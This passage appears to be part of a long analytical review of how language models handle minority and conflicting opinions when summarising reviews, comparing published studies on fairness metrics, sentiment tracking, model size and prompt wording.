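Most of the models tested did badly on the automatic scores. Averaged over the three ways of estimating shares, 36% to 46% of the Yelp summaries and 74% to 84% of the Amazon summaries under-represented at least one group. The Amazon figures are higher partly because each summary has to represent five groups instead of three. On 20 Yelp examples, human annotators found average shortfalls of 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points per group for four of the models, so about 8% to 14% of a typical summary's content went to the wrong group.

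The human-written summaries came from an earlier project and covered some of the same products and businesses. Zhang and colleagues scored them alongside GPT-3.5's summaries. In the table, the unfair rate is their BUR and the shortfall is their UER multiplied by 100. Lower is better for both.

| Score | Human, Amazon | GPT-3.5, Amazon | Human, Yelp | GPT-3.5, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair rate, word matching | 95.00 | 68.33 | 68.00 | 21.00 |
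| Unfair rate, BERTScore | 95.00 | 76.67 | 53.04 | 36.00 |
| Unfair rate, BARTScore | 91.67 | 93.33 | 56.00 | 64.00 |
| Shortfall, word matching | 18.50 | 3.97 | 26.43 | 3.12 |
| Shortfall, BERTScore | 18.50 | 5.99 | 7.90 | 4.76 |
| Shortfall, BARTScore | 9.44 | 9.51 | 10.11 | 6.27 |

The human summaries score worse than GPT-3.5's in nine of the twelve comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are even less fair. All three exceptions use BARTScore, the only version of the measure that the researchers checked against human counts. With BARTScore, the unfair rates on Amazon differ by one product, if the scores cover 60 products, as the percentages suggest, and on Yelp the human summaries have a better unfair rate but a worse shortfall.

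The largest differences in the table may be mistakes. The shortfalls in a summary can't add up to more than 100%, so the average can't exceed 20 with five groups or 33.3 with three. A shortfall of 18.50 on Amazon would mean people gave over 90% of a typical summary to the wrong groups, and 26.43 on Yelp would mean almost 80%. By comparison, a summary that left out both of the kettle's unhappy buyers would misplace only 25%. Shortfalls this large could arise if the program failed to match most of the words, because every group would then get a share near zero. The word-matching and BERTScore results for the human Amazon summaries are also identical to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for two such different methods.

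What remains is weak evidence, from an unreliable measure, that people and GPT-3.5 were about equally fair.

#### What the writers were told to do

Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning for Opinion Summarization*, paid three crowdworkers per product or business to write summaries of its reviews and told them to reflect users' "common opinions". If most reviews were negative about the sound quality, for example, the summary should be too. The instructions also asked for a text about as long as a single review. A crowdworker who left out a lone complaint was therefore following instructions, so the summaries aren't evidence of what people would write if asked to report the disagreement.

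The scores have no sign, so they also don't show whether the writers favoured the majority. Zhang and colleagues published two example summaries that went in opposite directions. One, of eight reviews of a Mexican restaurant, recommends it for margaritas and calls most of the food average at best. It leaves out the one review labelled negative, whose author wrote that they and a friend were both sick the day after eating there. The other, of reviews of a tank top, dwells on its faults and ignores the buyers who gave it four or five stars. Both count as unfair, but only the restaurant summary leaves out a small minority's complaint.

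The restaurant example also has a labelling problem. The program that labelled the Yelp reviews marked one as positive even though it calls a quesadilla "very soggy and tasteless" and the rest of the food far from good. The summary's lukewarm verdict on the food reflects that review quite well, but according to the labels, the only negative review the writer could have drawn on was the one about food poisoning.

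#### Could training data be the cause?

Language models plausibly represent minority opinions less, because they learn to summarise partly from examples, and examples whose writers had to report common opinions would teach them to do the same. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that minority viewpoints are often scarce in the text from which models learn. This is a different mechanism: a model might summarise a rare political opinion badly because it is unfamiliar, whereas complaints about leaking kettles are common.

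The comparison with human summaries doesn't test either mechanism. OpenAI hasn't published which summaries its models were trained on, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-3.5's training data included similar ones. Instructions to report common opinions would teach a model to favour the majority but not to give negative reviews extra coverage, so they could explain only part of what Li and colleagues found.

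Li and colleagues suggest studying the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer. A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on summaries of the same reviews. The first copy's summaries would come from writers told to report the common opinion, and the second's from writers told to report any disagreement. If the first copy then left out more minority opinions when summarising reviews of new products, the training examples would be a cause. Repeating the comparison on mostly positive and mostly negative sets of reviews would show whether the training examples also affect the preference for complaints.

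## Does the overall verdict follow the balance of the reviews?

A summary can include every complaint and still get the overall verdict wrong. "A superb kettle, although one leaked and one had a broken lid" and "A risky buy that boils fast, but one leaked and one had a broken lid" list the same two faults, but a shopper would probably buy the kettle after reading the first summary and not after reading the second.

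In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024) score the sentiment of a summary and compare it with the average sentiment of its reviews. They then change the ratio of positive to negative reviews and check whether the summary's verdict changes too. The second step matters because a model's training data may include what critics thought of a famous film, so the model could produce a fitting verdict without weighing the reviews it was given.

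### The test on films

The film data cover 9,095 films on Rotten Tomatoes, with about 27 reviews each. The site's staff write a critics' consensus for each film and label each review as positive or negative. The percentage of positive reviews, called the Tomatometer, is the verdict a summary should match. DeYoung and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to score sentiment from 0 to 1, using other text from film reviews.

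They tested fifteen summarising programs. Nine were fairly small models they trained on the film data, five were specialised systems from earlier research, and one was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Only GPT-4 resembles the models people use now, and newer models have long since replaced it. The table gives correlations between the sentiment of the summaries and the balance of the reviews for six of the programs.

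| Summariser | Original reviews | Some reviews removed | Best of five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| QT (copies sentences) | 0.79 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| PRIMERA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| LED | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| AceSum | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Human-written consensus | 0.84 | – | – |

On the original reviews, GPT-4 did better than the site's own staff. DeYoung and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that its longer summaries may have helped. GPT-4's summaries averaged 133 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 31 for the human ones.

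For the second step, DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on until none remained. They then did the same with the negative reviews. GPT-4 dropped from first place to ninth. They describe a substantial drop in general, but for the films only GPT-4's correlation fell much, and none of the other fourteen changed by more than about 0.04.

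They guess that the models may have memorised the original verdicts during training, or that the loss of strongly worded reviews may have made the task harder. Losing those reviews should have affected every program. Memorisation better explains GPT-4's result, because the prompt included the film's title, and deleting reviews doesn't erase what a model learned about the film in training. But the prompt also asked for an "opinionated summary", which may have led GPT-4 to favour one side when the reviews were mixed. Repeating the test without titles would help to separate these explanations.

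A correlation shows whether verdicts rise and fall with the reviews, but not by how much. A model that called a kettle "decent" when two of eight buyers liked it and "rather good" when all eight did could still get a very high correlation. DeYoung and colleagues also plotted the sentiment of the summaries against the share of positive reviews. In the human-written verdicts, sentiment rose about one for one with that share. The models' verdicts generally moved less than the reviews, and they tended to jump between low and high sentiment instead of passing through the middle.

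The jumps are most directly relevant to smoothing. If a film that 55% of critics liked gets a verdict that would suit a film 85% liked, the summary has presented a split as near agreement.

The test can't catch every such case, because it checks only the average. DeYoung and colleagues write that a summary of mixed reviews ought to convey that critics disagreed, but their sentiment score doesn't measure whether it does. A summary that called a kettle "decent" would get full marks even if four buyers were delighted and four were furious. *OpinioRAG* (2025), a later system for summarising large numbers of reviews, has a measure that is coarser still. It uses the same target as Nayeem and Rafiei, the dominant sentiment about each aspect, so "the lid is sturdy" counts as correct whether five of eight buyers thought so or all eight did.

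### The test on clinical trials

The second collection contains about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. Each summary should report a treatment effect if the pooled result is statistically significant. A program called RobotReviewer predicts whether each summary reports a significant effect.

RobotReviewer's classification of the human-written summaries matched the pooled result 68.6% of the time, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4's summaries. Neither figure means much, because only 31% to 35% of the Cochrane reviews in the development and test sets found a significant effect, so always writing "no effect" would be right 65% to 69% of the time. The F1 score averaged over the two possible answers is more useful, since always writing "no effect" would score only about 0.40. The human summaries scored 0.58, GPT-4's scored 0.63, and the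 others ranged from 0.41 to 0.57.

DeYoung and colleagues then took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials to reverse the pooled result. GPT-4's F1 fell to 0.51, which resembles the result for films. But even the experts' own summaries score only 0.58, so much of the error may come from RobotReviewer misreading the text, and the film results are stronger evidence.

### Writing five summaries and choosing one

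DeYoung and colleagues also tried a remedy that requires no retraining. The program writes five candidate summaries, using a search method that penalises candidates for resembling each other. For GPT-4, they sampled five answers instead. A second sentiment model estimates what share of the reviews is positive, and the program picks the candidate whose sentiment is closest to that share.

The last column of the table shows the results. The weakest program gained most, and GPT-4 gained little because it had little to gain on the original reviews. The researchers didn't report the remedy's results for the altered sets of film reviews, where GPT-4 had more room to improve.

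Some of the gain is guaranteed, because the same BERT model scores the candidates during selection and again in the evaluation. If an error by BERT moves a candidate's score closer to the target, the candidate is more likely to be selected, and the same error then improves its evaluation result. In one published example, for the comedy *You Don't Mess With the Zohan*, the target was 37%. The winning candidate scored 0.41, although it breaks off mid-sentence after "The script". The same text without those two words lost because it scored 0.43.

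The only independent check used PRIMERA's summaries. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs without knowing which summary the new method had selected, and significantly preferred the sentiment of the selected ones (*p* = 0.003). They had drawn the pairs from the 20% with the largest differences in sentiment, so the result supports the method's large corrections but provides little evidence about its small ones.

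A misleading summary of medical evidence can be worse than none, so the program may also abstain when summarising it. It publishes the most likely candidate that agrees with the majority vote of the trials, or nothing if no candidate agrees. GPT-4 abstained on 45% of the reviews, yet its F1 on the rest rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. The majority vote may also be the wrong target, since trials that are each too small to show an effect can show one when pooled. Abstaining would be less of a problem for an online shop than for a medical publisher, because the shop can always show the star ratings instead.

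### Do newer models follow the balance?

The closest later tests also come from medicine. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the trials behind 284 Cochrane conclusions. The models had to classify each outcome as higher, lower or no different with a treatment, or else classify the effect as uncertain or the data as insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the experts 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 60% of the time. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain", often choosing a firmer answer that seemed plausible. An opinion summary that turned divided reviews into a clear verdict would make a similar mistake.

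DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every trial on its own pointed to the experts' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. The comparison has two weaknesses. Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each trial pointed to, so the 92% partly reflects the model's agreement with itself. And when no trial pointed to the experts' answer, a model that faithfully followed the balance of the trials would be wrong, because the experts had reasons not to follow it, whereas following the balance is the whole task when summarising product reviews.

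Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, changed the evidence more drastically than DeYoung and colleagues had. They reversed the factual claims in every abstract behind 81 medical meta-analyses, then asked seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, for a conclusion. Each conclusion was scored from 0 to 5 against the true one. The models' scores fell from between 2.5 and 3.2 to about 1 when the abstracts were reversed. They had scored 1.3 to 2.1 when given only the title, so the reversed abstracts evidently outweighed their prior knowledge.

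Ha and colleagues treat this as a dangerous weakness because the models accepted false evidence. For opinion summarisation it is encouraging, because the verdict should change when the reviews do. But reversing every source is the easiest version of the test, and the models that summarised film reviews had trouble with smaller shifts. Ha and colleagues also avoided very well-known meta-analyses, so their models had less to recall than they would about a famous film.

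*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the AI summaries that TripAdvisor shows customers for 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for poorly rated hotels, at up to 0.45, so the summaries made good and bad hotels look more alike than the reviews did. Older models summarising Amazon reviews tilted the other way, towards complaints.

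The scoring tool may have created part of the gap. Quan and Shen used VADER, which adds up the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total to a score on the scale, so a text that is four-fifths praise can score close to 1. Suppose four reviews of a hotel score 0.95 and one scores −0.25. Their average is 0.71, but a summary that gave the negative review a fifth of its space could still score 0.94. Good hotels also have less room for a gap, because their reviews already score near the top. A fairer comparison would use the same tool to score human-written summaries of the same hotels.

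### What a shift in tone does to readers

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers act on a verdict that departs from the reviews. Their paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, is the published version of their study of how models soften single reviews, and it adds two newer models and an experiment with readers.

As before, GPT-4o mini labelled each source and its summary, and any difference between the two labels counted as a change of framing. The published average is 26.42%. UC San Diego's own account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes this as the share of review summaries that changed the sentiment, but the average also includes summaries of news interviews. Averaging the six models' figures separately gives about 22% for Amazon reviews and 30% for interviews. The review figures range from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B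 to 34.5% for Phi-3 Mini. The two 2025 models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, are at 28% and 27%.

Some of those changes are probably labelling errors. In a check on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o mini agreed with the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. If it independently mislabelled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would appear to change even if the summaries altered nothing. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true share of false alarms should be lower, but they could still account for much of the lowest rates of change.

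Mixed reviews cause a further problem, as one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out, because each text gets only one label. In a published example, the buyer of a Samsung tablet lists things to love, then complains about the storage, speakers and battery and returns it. GPT-4o mini labelled this review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative, which counts as a change of framing. Yet the summary seems fair, since it mentions both sides and the return.

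Another peer reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues accepted that they couldn't say whether people would do better, but argued that shops use models to summarise more reviews than people feasibly could.

One of their remedies shows the risk of optimising for such a measure. They made negative words less likely while the model was writing, which could easily suppress complaints. The method cut Llama 3 8B's rate of framing changes on Amazon reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference of nine summaries in a thousand.

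#### The experiment

Seventy people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% of the time after reading an original, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary. The abstract's "32% more likely" is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the summaries made people about 60% more likely to choose the product.

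The reported test statistic is consistent with roughly 700 decisions, or ten per person. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than 700 separate shoppers would provide, but the effect is large. The choice participants faced is less clear, though ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes it as one between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, 52% is close to chance, and 84% measures a preference for one product over another, not the share of shoppers who would buy it.

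The researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Such cases are rare, making up about 4% of the Amazon summaries from the four models with a published breakdown. The 84% therefore describes the effect of a strong shift when it occurs, and can't be combined with the 26% to estimate how often summaries mislead shoppers.

Each summary also covered only one review, so the experiment can't show how often a model leaves out disagreement between reviewers. It does suggest that if a summary of eight kettle reviews dropped both complaints, its tone would shift in the same direction as in the experiment, though probably by less, since most of the buyers were happy.

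Readers of the originals also saw longer, less tidy texts, and the published descriptions mention no group that read accurate summaries, so some of the difference could come from having a summary at all. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which adding AI summaries raised purchase rates, although no one had selected misleading ones. Customers also shifted some of their attention from detailed reviews to other hotels, which gave them fewer chances to notice a disagreement that the summary had left out.

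## How much do model family and size matter?

Among models capable of producing a summary at all, larger ones have tended to write somewhat better summaries and cover their sources a little more evenly, but they haven't clearly reduced the disadvantage minority opinions face. Nearly all the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, counted in billions (B). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish this number for their main commercial models, although a company's cheaper version is probably smaller than its flagship. Each study also measures results on its own scale, so comparisons are mostly useful between models in the same study.

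### Can a small model match GPT-5?

In the film study by Aghaebe and colleagues, five models summarised each film's reviews directly, using a prompt that asked for the full range of opinions. An LLM judge then scored the summaries from 0 to 10 on a five-criterion rubric for disagreement.

| Model | Coverage | Polarity | Contrast | Prevalence | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 7.06 | 6.66 | 6.83 | 8.11 |
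| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.30 | 6.36 | 6.67 | 8.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.12 | 6.68 | 6.87 | 8.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 3.81 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 4.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 2.16 |

Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, outscored GPT-5 on every criterion, though never by more than 0.08. The larger Qwen3-14B did better than the 4B model on groundedness but worse on contrast. Llama 3.1 8B has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but got about half its coverage score, so size alone can't explain the low Llama scores.

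Those scores are low partly because the models failed to do the task. For the film *The Words*, both Llama models produced code or coding instructions instead of a summary. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its worked example presents the reviews as quoted strings separated by commas, as in code.

The groundedness scores also suggest that the Llama models have problems besides smoothing over disagreement. A summary that only smooths can still be fully grounded, as Summary A is for the kettle, because the reviews support everything it says. Smoothing alone would therefore have left the Llama models' groundedness near 8.

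If failed outputs explained the whole shortfall, with each scoring zero and every other output scoring as well as GPT-5's, Llama 3.1 8B would have failed on roughly 39% to 51% of the films, depending on the criterion, and Llama 3.2 3B on roughly 73% to 82%. The true failure rates are probably lower, because Aghaebe and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and also found Llama summaries that favoured the majority and left out contested aspects. Scoring only the completed summaries would separate the effect of failed outputs from that of poor summaries.

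The failures also depend on the instructions. When the models first answered a series of questions about the reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.99 for coverage, almost the same as Qwen3-14B's 5.04.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B had almost the same contrast score (6.66 and 6.68), but this may reflect the judge more than the models. When Aghaebe and colleagues read the summaries themselves, they found that GPT-5 separated majority from minority views most systematically, while the Qwen models only occasionally acknowledged split opinions. The contrast score should capture that difference. However, Aghaebe and colleagues don't say that they hid the models' names while reading, so their expectations may have influenced them.

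### Does the minority gap shrink as models grow?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* covers a much wider range of models. The researchers had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 comments at a time on ten public questions, then scored the summaries with their trained judge. Overall scores run from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the five-point scale that human raters used.

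In three pairs of commercial models, the cheaper version scored higher. GPT-5 Mini beat GPT-5 (0.617), Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude Opus 4 (0.615 to 0.614), and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.605 to 0.594). Only the Gemini difference is clearly larger than the margins of error.

The Qwen3 series gives the best view of size, because it includes eight models from one company.

| Qwen3 model | Parameters used for each word | Overall score |
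|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | All | 0.550 |
| 1.7B | All | 0.583 |
| 4B | All | 0.575 |
| 8B | All | 0.575 |
| 14B | All | 0.584 |
| 32B | All | 0.609 |
| 30B | 3B | 0.571 |
| 235B | 22B | 0.593 |

The score rises in two jumps between 0.6B and 32B, not steadily as the researchers describe. More than half of the gain comes between 0.6B and 1.7B. The score then stays between 0.575 and 0.584 up to 14B, and rises again at 32B.

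The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. They fit the pattern fairly well if we count only the active parameters. The 30B model, with 3B active, scores about the same as the 4B model, and the 235B model, with 22B active, scores between the 14B and 32B models.

Representativeness is only one of the four ratings behind these overall scores, so a model can rank higher by writing more informative summaries without representing minority views any better.

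The minority gap for people with unusual answers varied little between models, from 0.031 to 0.040. Even if size explained all of that variation, moving from the worst model to the best would remove less than a quarter of the gap. The models' average representativeness scores differed by much more, roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so the better models seem to have raised both groups' scores by similar amounts.

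Any bias in the trained judge against unusual wording would probably affect every model similarly, so it matters less for this comparison.

#### Majority bias in the Amazon reviews

The Amazon results from Li and colleagues are more relevant to the question, because the minority in those reviews is the less common sentiment and not a set of unusual answers. For each of thirteen models, they calculated how much the coverage of a sentiment changed depending on which sentiment dominated the set, and reported the largest change. With GPT-3.5, for example, coverage of positive reviews was 0.067 below average when most reviews were negative and 0.003 below when most were positive, a shift of 0.064. The shift would be zero for a model whose coverage of each sentiment stayed the same whichever sentiment was in the majority.

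The table shows this majority shift beside the two coverage measures, all for Amazon reviews. Lower is better throughout, and the models in each family run from smallest to largest. (OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so its place in the order is an assumption.)

| Family | Equal Coverage | Coverage Parity | Majority shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 0.079, 0.079 | 0.019, 0.020 | 0.064, 0.074 |
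| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | 0.088, 0.074, 0.074 | 0.022, 0.010, 0.008 | 0.087, 0.064, 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 0.081, 0.077 | 0.021, 0.016 | 0.079, 0.083 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.083, 0.068 | 0.016, 0.011 | 0.062, 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 27B | 0.084, 0.075 | 0.022, 0.021 | 0.085, 0.080 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet | 0.079, 0.077 | 0.016, 0.017 | 0.079, 0.072 |

The largest model in every family did at least as well as the smallest on Equal Coverage. On Coverage Parity, the largest model did better in four families and worse by only 0.001 in the other two. The majority shift hardly improved with size, falling in four families and rising in two. Its average over the six families was 0.076 for the smallest models and 0.073 for the largest.

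In most families, the larger models had less of a consistent lean towards complaints than the smaller ones, but they favoured the majority side almost as much.

### Which family is fairest?

Besides the Amazon reviews, Li and colleagues used two collections of tweets and two of news articles. Across all five datasets, they found that larger models were generally fairer in the Llama 2, Claude 3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 families, but not consistently among the GPT and Llama 3.1 models. GPT-4 was very slightly fairer than GPT-3.5 on Equal Coverage but less fair on Coverage Parity. Llama 3.1 8B was also fairer than the 70B model on Equal Coverage but less fair on Coverage Parity.

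The ranking of families depends even more on the measure:

| Model | Rank on Equal Coverage | Rank on Coverage Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 10 | 1 |

Across all thirteen models, the two rankings correlate at only about 0.12. Li and colleagues name Claude 3 Sonnet the fairest model, which is reasonable because it does well on both measures, though it comes first on neither.

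Some of this instability comes from how they combined scores across collections. They rescaled each collection's scores so that the fairest model got 0 and the least fair got 1, then averaged them. On one set of political tweets, all thirteen models had Equal Coverage scores between 0.043 and 0.048. After rescaling, a gap of 0.005 on those tweets counts as much as a gap of 0.020 on the Amazon reviews, where the models' scores were further apart.

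*When Bigger Isn't Better* concludes that medium-sized models are the fairest. The researchers tested 13 open models, from 1B to 72B parameters, on 181 news events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers had all covered. Based on five fairness measures together, the researchers preferred Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to both smaller and larger models in the same families.

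That conclusion doesn't hold in the study's simplest test. Each event had equal numbers of articles from the three political positions, so a fair summary should give each position about a third of its content. The difference between the largest and smallest shares shows how far a model's summaries are from an equal split.

| Family | Smallest model | Medium-sized favourite | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
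| Gemma 3 | 0.20 (1B) | 0.37 (12B) | 0.56 (27B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.30 (1B) | 0.47 (8B) | 0.51 (70B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.48 (1.5B) | 0.40 (7B) | 0.29 (72B) |

The smallest model is the most even in two of the families, and the largest model is the most even in the third. The classifier that assigned the political labels was trained on whole news articles, so it may be unreliable on summaries. It labelled only 4% to 22% of each model's content as centrist. The models could all share a real bias, or the classifier could tend to label most summary text as partisan. Running it on summaries written to be centrist would help to show which.

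### Do newer models use conflicting sources more evenly?

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from 2024 and 2025. In one task, the models summarised sets of about four or five sources with conflicting perspectives on political and social questions.

The researchers estimated each source's contribution by using a small language model to calculate how probable the summary was with and without that source, for every combination of the other sources. They converted the contributions into an unevenness score from 0 (all sources contributed equally) to 100 (everything came from one source). The score agreed with human judgements of balance about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa about 0.5).

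| Model | Unevenness (lower is better) | Claims that the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.8 | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0 | 63.7% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 31.0 | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 70.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 34.5 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 72.3% |

In both families with two sizes, the larger model used its sources more evenly, but the differences between models are small. With four sources, contributions of 45%, 25%, 20% and 10% would score about 37, like Llama 3.1 8B, the worst model. Contributions of 40%, 25%, 25% and 10% would score 30, like GPT-5, the best. The gap therefore amounts to moving roughly five percentage points from the most-used source to another. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, did better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

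Size helped less on a task that combined reviews with medical cases, where some sources were more specific than others. On that task, gpt-oss 120B treated the sources slightly less evenly than the 20B version did (23.8 to 21.8).

The most even summaries weren't the most faithful. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more unsupported claims than gpt-oss 20B, possibly because they added their own explanations of why people disagree. The unevenness score doesn't show whether the neglected sources contained a minority view, so it can't replace the majority shift from the Amazon study.

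### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could let them list and count the opinions first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides the most direct evidence. In its tests, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.580 with reasoning and 0.576 without, a difference within the margins of error. This is only one model, and the score is for overall quality, so reasoning might still help with minority opinions.

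No published study appears to have tested how models released in 2026 treat minority opinions in reviews. The closest is *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), in which eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered medical questions using studies that disagreed. The researchers examined 5,376 answers that didn't resolve the conflict correctly, and in 69% of them the model hadn't settled on a main conclusion.

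The stronger models more often failed by choosing a conclusion that had some support but differed from the reference answer. This accounted for 29% of GPT-6.1 Terra's failures and 42% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's. In one case, about a gene variant and bowel cancer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B listed the opposing studies without choosing between them, while Gemini 3.6 Flash relied on a meta-analysis among its sources and concluded that the variant lowers the risk.

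That benchmark counts listing both sides as a failure, but a summary of conflicting kettle reviews should list both. If stronger models are also more likely to pick a side when they summarise reviews, they could smooth over more disagreement than weaker ones. However, the medical questions required a decision, so the results don't show how these models behave when they only have to report what people think.

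## Do prompts, length and input order change the result?

Rewording the prompt has had little effect in published tests. Asking a model to be fair made almost no difference, and asking it to count the opinions first improved scores by a few points at most, usually in combination with another instruction. Changing the length and randomness settings also changed the scores, sometimes without restoring any missing opinion. The order of the sources affected summaries of three long news articles, but researchers saw no sign of this with hundreds of short comments. Nearly all of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

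### Six ways to ask

The broadest comparison of prompts comes from *REFER* (September 2025), in which Huang and colleagues tested six styles:

- A plain request to "write a short text containing the salient information".
- The same request with "be fair with your output" in front.
- A persona, which begins "You are an unbiased person".
- Step-by-step reasoning, which begins "Let's think step by step".
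- Four cooperating agents, meaning separate calls to the model in different roles. One writes the summary, one counts the opinions, one compares the summary with the count, and a "senior editor" revises it.
- REFER, or frequency framed prompting, which begins "Let's first determine how many reviews" are positive and negative, then requests a "balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency" of these opinions.

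REFER draws on a finding from psychology that people reason more accurately about "ten out of 100 cases" than about a probability of 10%. Huang and colleagues thought that models trained on human writing might too. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they never had the models use percentages instead of counts. Any benefit could instead come from checking the balance before writing.

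The prompt wording is also ambiguous. If six kettle buyers are happy and two are unhappy, a "balanced" summary could mean Summary C, which gives each side half the space, while a summary that "reflects the frequency" would be Summary B.

Huang and colleagues tried the other five styles with and without the counting instruction, using the same five models and the same 900 sets of reviews and 900 sets of tweets. Some sets were evenly split and others were split 75/25.

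### Does counting first help?

In the study's main table, a minus sign means an improvement, although the caption says a plus sign does. Lower scores are better, and the paper's text describes a fall as an improvement. The appendix confirms this reading for SPD, the gap between the summary's balance and the reviews'. For GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, the table gives the effect of counting on SPD as −4.07, and the appendix shows the gap shrinking on all three kinds of review set. For Llama 3.1 8B with the plain request, the table gives +5.90, and the gap grows on all three. Some of the SPD changes still don't match the appendix. For GPT-4o with the plain request, for example, the signs differ.

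The table below instead uses BUR, the percentage of summaries that count as unfair. Each cell gives the BUR for reviews, first without the counting instruction and then with it.

| Style | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.6 → 58.8 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 55.4 → 56.7 | 57.2 → 62.2 | 58.2 → 59.7 |
| "Be fair" | 56.6 → 56.0 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 55.2 → 54.1 | 59.3 → 58.0 | 58.2 → 56.7 |
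| Unbiased persona | 57.3 → 56.3 | 55.2 → 53.3 | 54.9 → 54.3 | 57.0 → 57.0 | 59.0 → 55.3 |
| Step by step | 57.4 → 56.7 | 55.2 → 51.4 | 54.9 → 52.7 | 56.2 → 56.7 | 58.2 → 55.6 |
| Four agents | 56.3 → 56.8 | 54.4 → 56.0 | 54.4 → 54.6 | 63.2 → 59.4 | 57.1 → 57.3 |

Among prompts without counting, style hardly matters. For every model except Llama 8B, these alternatives are all within 1.3 points of the plain request.

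Counting on its own made four of the five models worse, but adding it to "be fair", the persona or step-by-step reasoning lowered the unfair rate in 14 of 15 cases. Huang and colleagues found that these combinations gave statistically significant improvements in most models. The largest drop was 3.7 points, or about 33 summaries in 900, for GPT-4o mini with step-by-step reasoning. With the agents, counting helped only Llama 8B, possibly because one agent was already counting the opinions.

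Step-by-step reasoning is the style most likely to have dated, since many current models reason before answering without being told to.

#### The trouble with Llama 8B

For Llama 8B, adding the count to the plain request raised the unfair rate by five points. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models are worse at following complex instructions. In their one example, which uses reviews of a water filter, the 70B model began with the number of positive and negative reviews, as instructed. The 8B model skipped the count and began "Overall, this product has mixed reviews", then described what some users liked and others disliked.

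That opening doesn't follow the instruction, but it doesn't smooth over the disagreement either, since a shopper would learn from either summary that opinions were divided. The 8B model's summaries also varied more in length than the others (the middle half ran from about 95 to 205 words), which makes its scores harder to compare.

#### Better for whom?

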